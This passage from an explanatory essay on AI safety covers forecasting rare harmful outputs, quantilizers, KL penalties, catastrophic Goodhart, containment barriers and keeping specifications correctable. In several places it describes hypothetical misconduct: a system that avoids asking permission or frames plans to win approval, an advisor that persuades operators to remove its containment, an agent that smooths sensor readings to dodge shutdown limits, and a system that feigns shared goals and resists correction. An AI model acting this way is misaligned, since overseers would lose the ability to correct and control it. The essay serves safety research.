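Testers can also try to predict rare failures from a trend in common ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for chatbots, which may receive billions of requests after developers test them on only a few thousand. For each request, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, which they call the request's *elicitation probability*, instead of recording only whether a harmful answer occurred. A request that a model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in thousands of attempts.

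They then look at how the highest probabilities rise as the number of requests grows. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.03 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1.8 percent chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −8 and −4, so the logarithm has halved. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 will have a 14 percent chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 a 37 percent chance. Developers who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no harmful answers.

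Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, predicts a trend like this for many distributions. The highest values in a large sample tend to follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that a suitably transformed elicitation probability follows the Gumbel pattern, and they fit a straight line to the ten highest values in the test.

The main experiments used 100 to 1,000 requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast a probability for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test results. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that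 missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have missed by more than a factor of a thousand.

They also tested whether instructions that assign a model a job, such as health assistant, could lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by only 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rose to 0.14 when none of the tested instructions had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when developers most need a forecast.

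Jones and colleagues didn't test forecasts for deployments more than about a thousand times the size of the test. They think the method could extend to billions of requests, but checking this would be extremely expensive. They also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to the model and people start using it in new ways once they see what it can do.

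The method works only if mild failures warn of severe ones. They do when a specification gives harm slightly too little weight, because the error grows steadily with the harm and testers could extend the trend to Plan 4. The building's security system gives no such warning, because its score is accurate until the cameras show a false picture. An optimizer is also more like the adaptive attackers than the ordinary users, since it looks for whatever scores highest.

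### Possible is not the same as likely

The theorems about sampling, like the theorem about the Pareto frontier, show only that a terrible specification is possible, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues concede that the specification with the spike is "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural specifications that meet a strict guarantee to be well aligned with human values. Optimists can reasonably ask why training would put a spike at the worst possible place.

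Machine learning seems to favor simple functions, so Cross and colleagues consider a *simplicity prior*, which gives a function lower probability if the shortest program that computes it is longer. In the standard version, each additional bit of program length halves the probability. If adding a particular spike to a correct specification takes 30 bits, the version with that spike is about a billion times less probable than the correct one.

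There may be a great many possible spikes, which would weaken this argument for the optimists' view. If 20 of the 30 bits specify one of about a million bad places, there are about a million such specifications. Together they are only about a thousand times less probable than the correct one.

A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language. For any function, someone could design a programming language that expresses it in a single bit. Cross and colleagues point out that one can therefore make the probability of a given function as large or as small as one likes by choosing a different universal Turing machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs. Nobody would choose such a contrived language on purpose, but to get a useful number, we still need to know which functions are simple *for a particular training process*, and we can't infer that from what seems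 simple to people.

For a neural network that receives only footage from the guarded building, for example, "the picture looks normal" may be a simpler goal than "the building is secure", because it requires no knowledge of what is happening in the building. Both goals fit the records of ordinary nights equally well, so a preference for simplicity could lead training to the wrong one. That preference is a good reason to doubt that training will produce an arbitrary spike, but it doesn't rule out a wrong goal that is simpler than the right one.

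The maze experiments by Gleave and colleagues provide some evidence about faults that nobody planted. Besides building Mirage, the researchers learned reward functions with four methods. New agents trained on two of these functions did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The other two functions came from versions of a method that trains a reward function and an agent together from an expert's behavior. Those original agents did well, with average true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained from scratch on the same two functions averaged −27.3 and −30.7, about as bad as with Mirage. The functions seem to have been reasonable on the transitions that the original agents made and wrong about many others.

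Specifications that look right in familiar situations and fail under a new optimizer can therefore arise without anyone designing them. But these two were easy to catch. Even on transitions from an agent moving at random, their EPIC distances from the true reward were 0.57 and 0.78, far above those of the functions that worked. Only Mirage passed the random test and then failed in training. Four learning methods in one small maze are limited evidence, and a stronger optimizer might have found faults in the two good functions too. Still, the result is what the optimists would predict if the faults that training produces are usually broad enough for a varied sample to find.

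## Acting on an incomplete check

A varied sample may catch most of the faults that training produces, but testers can rarely show that it caught them all. Developers who want to proceed anyway can weaken the optimizer, limit what it can affect, keep correcting the specification, or choose one that leads to outcomes people already understand. Each option gives some protection against outcomes nobody examined, but depends on an assumption that testers must check separately.

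### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a weaker kind of optimizer, the *quantilizer*, in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the paper and summarized how a quantilizer works. It starts from a *base distribution*, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each. It ranks these actions by the specification and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

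Discarding everything below the top fraction makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before. If bad actions have a share p of the base distribution, then even if they all score highly,

chance of a bad action ≤ p / q

If the base rate of bad actions is one in 10,000 and q is 1 percent, the chance that the quantilizer picks a bad action is at most 1 percent. This limit holds however badly the specification overrates the bad actions, because the quantilizer uses only their rank.

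Suppose a manager chooses Plan 1 in 50 percent of decisions, Plan 2 in 30 percent, Plan 4 in 0.01 percent and Plan 3 in the rest. A quantilizer uses these frequencies as its base distribution, and its specification gives harm a weight of 0.9 instead of 1.

| Fraction q | Chance of Plan 4 | Average intended value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent (copies the manager) | 0.01 percent | 19.5 |
| 10 percent | 0.1 percent | 19.98 |
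| 1 percent | 1 percent | 19.8 |
| 0.1 percent | 10 percent | 18 |
| 0.01 percent | 100 percent | 0 |

The quantilizer does better than the manager at 10 percent because it drops Plans 2 and 3, but at 0.01 percent it behaves like a strict maximizer and loses everything.

Quantilizing also gives up most of the benefit of rare good actions. If the manager would also choose Plan 5 once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with a q of 1 percent would average about 30 points, while a maximizer would get 1,000. MIRI acknowledges that the method reduces both the benefits and the risks of very capable systems.

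The limit is only as good as the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust one built from human behavior: a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make. Testers can also sample the base distribution directly, which is much easier than examining everything the optimizer could reach. They need about 30,000 random draws with no bad outcomes to be 95 percent confident that the base rate is below one in 10,000.

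Developers of language models often use a similar method called *best-of-N*, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance of keeping a bad answer is at most N times the chance of drawing one in a single try, so drawing 100 answers gives about the same protection as a q of 1 percent. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that best-of-N would be ideal if the scores were perfect, but can fail when they are a poor approximation.

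### When the quantilizer's guarantee helps

The factor of 1/q applies to the amount of harm as well as to probabilities. MIRI reports Taylor's result that, on average, a quantilizer with a q of 10 percent does at most 10 times as much harm as its base distribution, and one with a q of 1 percent at most 100 times as much. This limit is more reassuring about rare disasters than about common small harms. In the production example, the specification overrates the manager's choices by about 1 point on average. At a q of 1 percent, the guarantee allows an average error of 103 points, though the actual average is 2.

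Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds that quantilization offers the best available guarantee if the specification can underrate an action by only a limited amount but can overrate one by any amount. If the overrating has a known limit instead, either full optimization or plain imitation offers a better guarantee. Developers with a reliable limit on errors may therefore not need to quantilize.

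Quantilization guarantees nothing if there is no limit on how good or bad the effects ignored by the specification can be. Suppose half of a person's ordinary actions do 100 points of good and the other half do 100 points of harm, and the specification ignores both effects. They cancel on average, so the base distribution looks safe. But if the harmful actions score slightly higher, a quantilizer will choose only harmful actions. MIRI lists cases like this, where ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad, among the method's weaknesses.

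Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed specifications. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to stay upright and move forward, but its specification rewarded leaning forward. An agent trained to maximize that reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and they beat the maximizer on all three tasks.

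Quantilizers did not do as well when compared with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations. The strictest quantilizer, with a q of 1 percent, was clearly better than this agent at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, a car on a hill and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. A trained quantilizer only approximates the ideal one and learns from a limited number of demonstrations, so developers can't assume the theoretical limit applies to a real system.

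Repeated decisions weaken the protection too. If each decision has a 1 percent chance of going badly, the chance that at least one of 100 independent decisions goes badly is 63 percent. Some disasters require several steps in a row. Suppose a person takes each of two risky steps 1 percent of the time, independently, and so takes both once in 10,000 times. A system that quantilizes each step separately at 1 percent might take both every time. Quantilizing the pair as a single decision at 1 percent limits the chance of taking both to 1 percent, but then the system can't select as strictly at each step.

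A quantilizer could also build a maximizer to do its task, since that may be an effective way to get a high score. MIRI argues that it would rarely do so if building a maximizer is a bizarre action in the base distribution. This is less reassuring if the base distribution comes from AI engineers, for whom building one may not be bizarre.

### Penalizing departures from a base policy

Developers who train language models on human ratings usually limit optimization in another way. They start with a *base policy*, the model's behavior before this training, and subtract a penalty from the score as the model's behavior departs from it. The usual measure of departure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

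KL = sum over all outcomes of P × ln(P / B)

Here P is an outcome's probability under the new policy and B is its probability under the base policy. The system maximizes its average score minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

If the manager is the base policy, always choosing Plan 4 gives a KL divergence of ln(10,000), or about 9.2. With a weight of 0.9, Plan 4 scores 79 points more than Plan 1. The penalty for always choosing Plan 4 is 184 points when β is 20, but only 46 when β is 5. The best policy chooses Plan 4 about 0.5 percent of the time when β is 20, 22 percent when β is 10, and 99.9 percent when β is 5. A fairly small change in the penalty can therefore determine whether the system is safe or useless.

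Unlike a quantilizer, this system also responds to the size of the score. If Plan 4 were ten times as large, it would score 1,000 points, and the system would choose it almost every time, even with a β of 20. A quantilizer with a q of 1 percent would still choose it at most 1 percent of the time.

Marklund and colleagues use a KL penalty to prove what they call *Goldilocks' law*. However little information designers can provide about the intended value, some combination of specification and amount of optimization does better on average than the best policy chosen without any information. The proof assumes only that the policies that looked equally good beforehand sometimes turn out to differ in value. Since Theorem 1 implies that a sufficiently capable system with too little information will do badly, an intermediate amount of optimization does better than either extreme.

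The production example shows the same pattern, with the best results in the middle of the table. But Goldilocks' law shows only that a good combination exists. Developers can't use it to work out which specification to write, how much to optimize or how much they will gain. The gain could be tiny, and developers who guess wrong could end up worse off than if they hadn't optimized.

Cross and colleagues, whose theorems concern optimization that grows without limit, also recommend limiting it, and give quantilizers as an example.

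### Why a penalty can fail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty may not help if the errors in the scores are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls only slowly as its size grows. For example, if the chance of an error larger than t points is 1/t², errors above a million points occur once in a trillion outcomes.

A system could behave normally 99.99 percent of the time and choose outcomes with these errors the other 0.01 percent. This adds at least 100 points to the average score, with a KL of only about 0.002. If the errors are above a billion points, the system needs to choose them only once in ten million outcomes to gain the same 100 points, and the KL falls to about 0.000002. By finding ever larger errors, the system can raise its score without limit and with almost no penalty. It nearly always behaves as the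 base policy would, so it does hardly any more good.

If the errors are light-tailed, large ones become rare too quickly for this to work. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty then raises the true value without limit, provided that the errors are independent of the true value and the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of the true value.

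The name "catastrophic Goodhart" overstates the result. Kwa and colleagues prove that the system can end up no more useful than the base policy, which is not dangerous if the base policy is safe. A disaster also requires the outcomes with the largest errors to be very harmful. This can happen when a system gets a high score by causing harm, as in Plan 4.

Heavy-tailed errors can also be a problem for quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues consider an optimizer that picks at random from all outcomes above some score. If the errors are independent of the true value and their tails are heavy enough, raising the required score eventually brings the average true value back to its level without any selection. The same happens to a quantilizer as q shrinks, although the p/q limit on bad outcomes still applies.

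Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available models that score text to see what errors look like in practice. The scores looked light-tailed in most of their tests, including one with 16,000 answers from a chatbot, but one test with random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best example 1 percent of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL of more than 13.

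These results suggest that the failure wasn't a danger for those two models, but both were small, and light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues warn that future scoring methods could have heavy-tailed errors, since many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed. Capping the score prevents this particular failure, but the system could still choose a bad outcome that gets the maximum score.

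### Limiting what the system can affect

Developers can also leave the optimizer at full strength and shrink its reachable set. In Marklund and colleagues' energy-grid example, the energy company could stop the software agent from loosening the shutdown limits or altering the test simulator by storing both where the agent has no permission to change them.

But the agent may also write the code that passes sensor readings to the shutdown system. If that code smooths out brief peaks, the readings will cross the limits less often, even though the limits haven't changed. To prevent this, the company needs to know everything that can affect the shutdown system. That is still a modeling problem, but a much smaller one than predicting everything the agent could do to the grid.

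Suppose a barrier normally restricts an optimizer to Plans 1 to 3 but fails 1 percent of the time, and harm has a weight of 0.9. The average loss falls from 20 to 0.2. A second barrier with the same failure rate would reduce it to 0.002 if the two fail independently, but would not reduce it further if one stolen password opens both. A failure rate measured in ordinary use may also be too low, because an optimizer that scores higher by getting past a barrier may search for a way through, as the OpenAI agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

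A system that can only give advice still affects the world through the people who follow it, and it might persuade an operator to remove the barrier that contains it. Testers therefore have to model its operators as well as its software before they count it as contained.

A barrier can also block good outcomes. A cap of 50 units of harm excludes Plan 4 but also Plan 5, which is worth 980 points more than anything left. Taylor's *targeted-impact* version of quantilization is meant to reduce this loss by keeping the system's impact low only within a chosen domain. The grid agent, for example, could schedule repairs freely but would have to stay close to ordinary practice in anything that affects the shutdown system. But the developers would have to know in advance which domains are dangerous.

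### Keeping the specification open to correction

Most developers expect to revise a specification after release. In the post that started the discussion of fragility, Grace argued that if AI systems spread gradually, the result depends on whether people can correct them faster than their influence grows. She saw this as an empirical question, and it wasn't obvious to her that the answer would be bad.

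The optimizer's choice depends on how fast people correct the error and how fast AI systems gain influence. Suppose a specification gives harm 10 percent too little weight, and people halve the error every year. AI systems start with 1 percent of the influence over production and can carry out Plan 4 once they have more than half. If their influence doubles every six months, they pass half within three years, when the error is down to 1.25 percent, small enough for the optimizer to choose Plan 1. If it doubles every two months, they pass half within one year, when the error is still 5 percent, and the optimizer chooses Plan 4.

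Marklund and colleagues suggest that systems should keep learning people's preferences while they operate, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a similar remedy for omitted attributes. People could give feedback on what they see the system do, and the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and infer what people want from its surroundings. Designers would then have less to specify in advance, because they could concentrate on the choices that come up. But a system asks only when it is unsure, and one that has learned the wrong weight for harm may be confident about Plan 4 and so not ask about it.

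A value specification is easier to correct if developers keep it separate from the system's predictions. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares two ways to build a system that makes predictions and acts on them. Developers can build the costs of different mistakes into training, or train the system to predict accurately and apply the costs afterward. Suppose a system trained the second way predicts the chance that a pump will fail. If missing a failure costs nine times as much as a needless repair, the operator should repair the pump whenever that chance is at least 10 percent. If the costs later become equal, the operator can raise the threshold to 50 percent without retraining the system.

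Gans proves that under certain conditions, applying the costs after training is at least as good as building them into training, for every possible set of costs. Building them in can make the system ignore distinctions that didn't matter under the old costs, and no later adjustment can recover those distinctions. In the production example, designers can correct the weight by changing one number if the system predicts output and harm separately, but they may need to retrain a system that predicts only a combined score.

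This advantage disappears if people find it too hard to apply the costs correctly, and Gans shows that building the costs in can then be better. Keeping values separate also can't correct for anything the system never learned to predict.

### When an early step cannot be undone

Correction does not help after an irreversible mistake. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion of Grace's post, suggested that a system would presumably ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible if it understood and respected people's wish to stay in control. People could then still change course even if AI systems became powerful very quickly.

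Suppose the optimizer is about to carry out Plan 4, and pausing for permission would lower the result's value by 2 points. Without a pause, the result is worth 0. With a pause, it is worth 18 if people correct the weight in time and −2 if they don't. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a correction is above 10 percent.

The optimizer's own specification leads to the opposite answer. With a weight of 0.9, a correction would lower the score under that specification by 79 points. A system that only maximizes the specification therefore has a reason to avoid asking, or to describe the plan in a way that gets approval. Developers need to build in the habit of asking separately from the specification, and test it separately too. Another participant in the discussion raised the related objection that a system only pretending to share its developers' goals might interfere with their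 attempts to correct it.

The system also has to recognize which steps are irreversible. Deleting the only copy of a file is an obvious case, but a series of small purchases that together use up the money needed for Plan 1 is harder to spot. To notice cases like this, someone has to work out which outcomes will still be reachable after each step.

People can sometimes choose steps that keep several options open. Turner describes someone who isn't sure whether apples or bananas are better and so avoids throwing out all of either. He also reports a proof that, in a standard model of decision-making, an agent that knows nothing about its true goal can't guarantee that it will lose less than half of the value it could have achieved. Keeping options open helps only if the agent eventually learns more about what people want.

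### Staying with outcomes people understand

Developers choosing between specifications can prefer one whose highest-scoring outcomes resemble things people have seen before. People judge these outcomes more reliably, and tests are more likely to include similar ones.

The simplest way to keep a system in familiar territory is to reward it for acting as people do. Marklund and colleagues contrast this with *consequentialist* objectives, which score only the outcome. They note that the great promise of very capable AI is that it could do things people don't know how to do. A designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but can't give it demonstrations to imitate. In the production example, allowing only plans that do no more harm than Plan 3 would exclude Plan 5 as well as Plan 4, just as the cap on harm would.

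A less restrictive approach is *pessimism*, which *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes as a remedy for the failures of best-of-N. A pessimistic system scores an outcome lower when it is less certain how good that outcome is. Suppose the designers think the correct weight on harm is between 0.8 and 1.2 and score each plan by its worst case in that range. Plan 1 gets 18 points, Plan 4 gets −200 and Plan 5 gets 800. The optimizer now rejects Plan 4 but still chooses Plan 5 if it can reach it.

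That protection covers only the uncertainty that the designers thought to include. If Plan 5 also pollutes a river and the specification leaves out rivers, trying every weight in the range won't reveal the problem. A rule against unfamiliar plans might prevent the pollution, because it doesn't require anyone to know what could go wrong.

Testers also need to measure how familiar the outcome is, not just how familiar its description is. In the guarded building, a faked recording looks like a recording of any quiet night, so requiring familiar recordings gives the optimizer even more reason to fake one.

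### Questions to ask about someone else's check

People who decide whether to release a system often rely on a check that someone else ran. The five questions below, answered for the production example, help them find gaps in that check.

| Question | Answer for the production plans | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which errors did the testers try? | Wrong weights on harm, harm left out and reversed signs | Whether anything matters besides output and harm |
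| How did they generate the outcomes? | They listed three plans by hand and added two later | Whether there are others, since both additions changed the verdict |
| How strong was their search compared with the system to be released? | It always found the highest-scoring plan on the list, but could not invent new ones | What a system that can invent plans would choose |
| Who judged the outcomes? | A formula that is correct by assumption | How well people would judge real plans without such a formula |
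| What limit on the loss do they claim for outcomes they did not examine? | None from the list alone; at most 3 points if the error in the weight is at most 3 percent and no plan can do more than 50 units of harm | Whether the limits on the error and the harm will hold |
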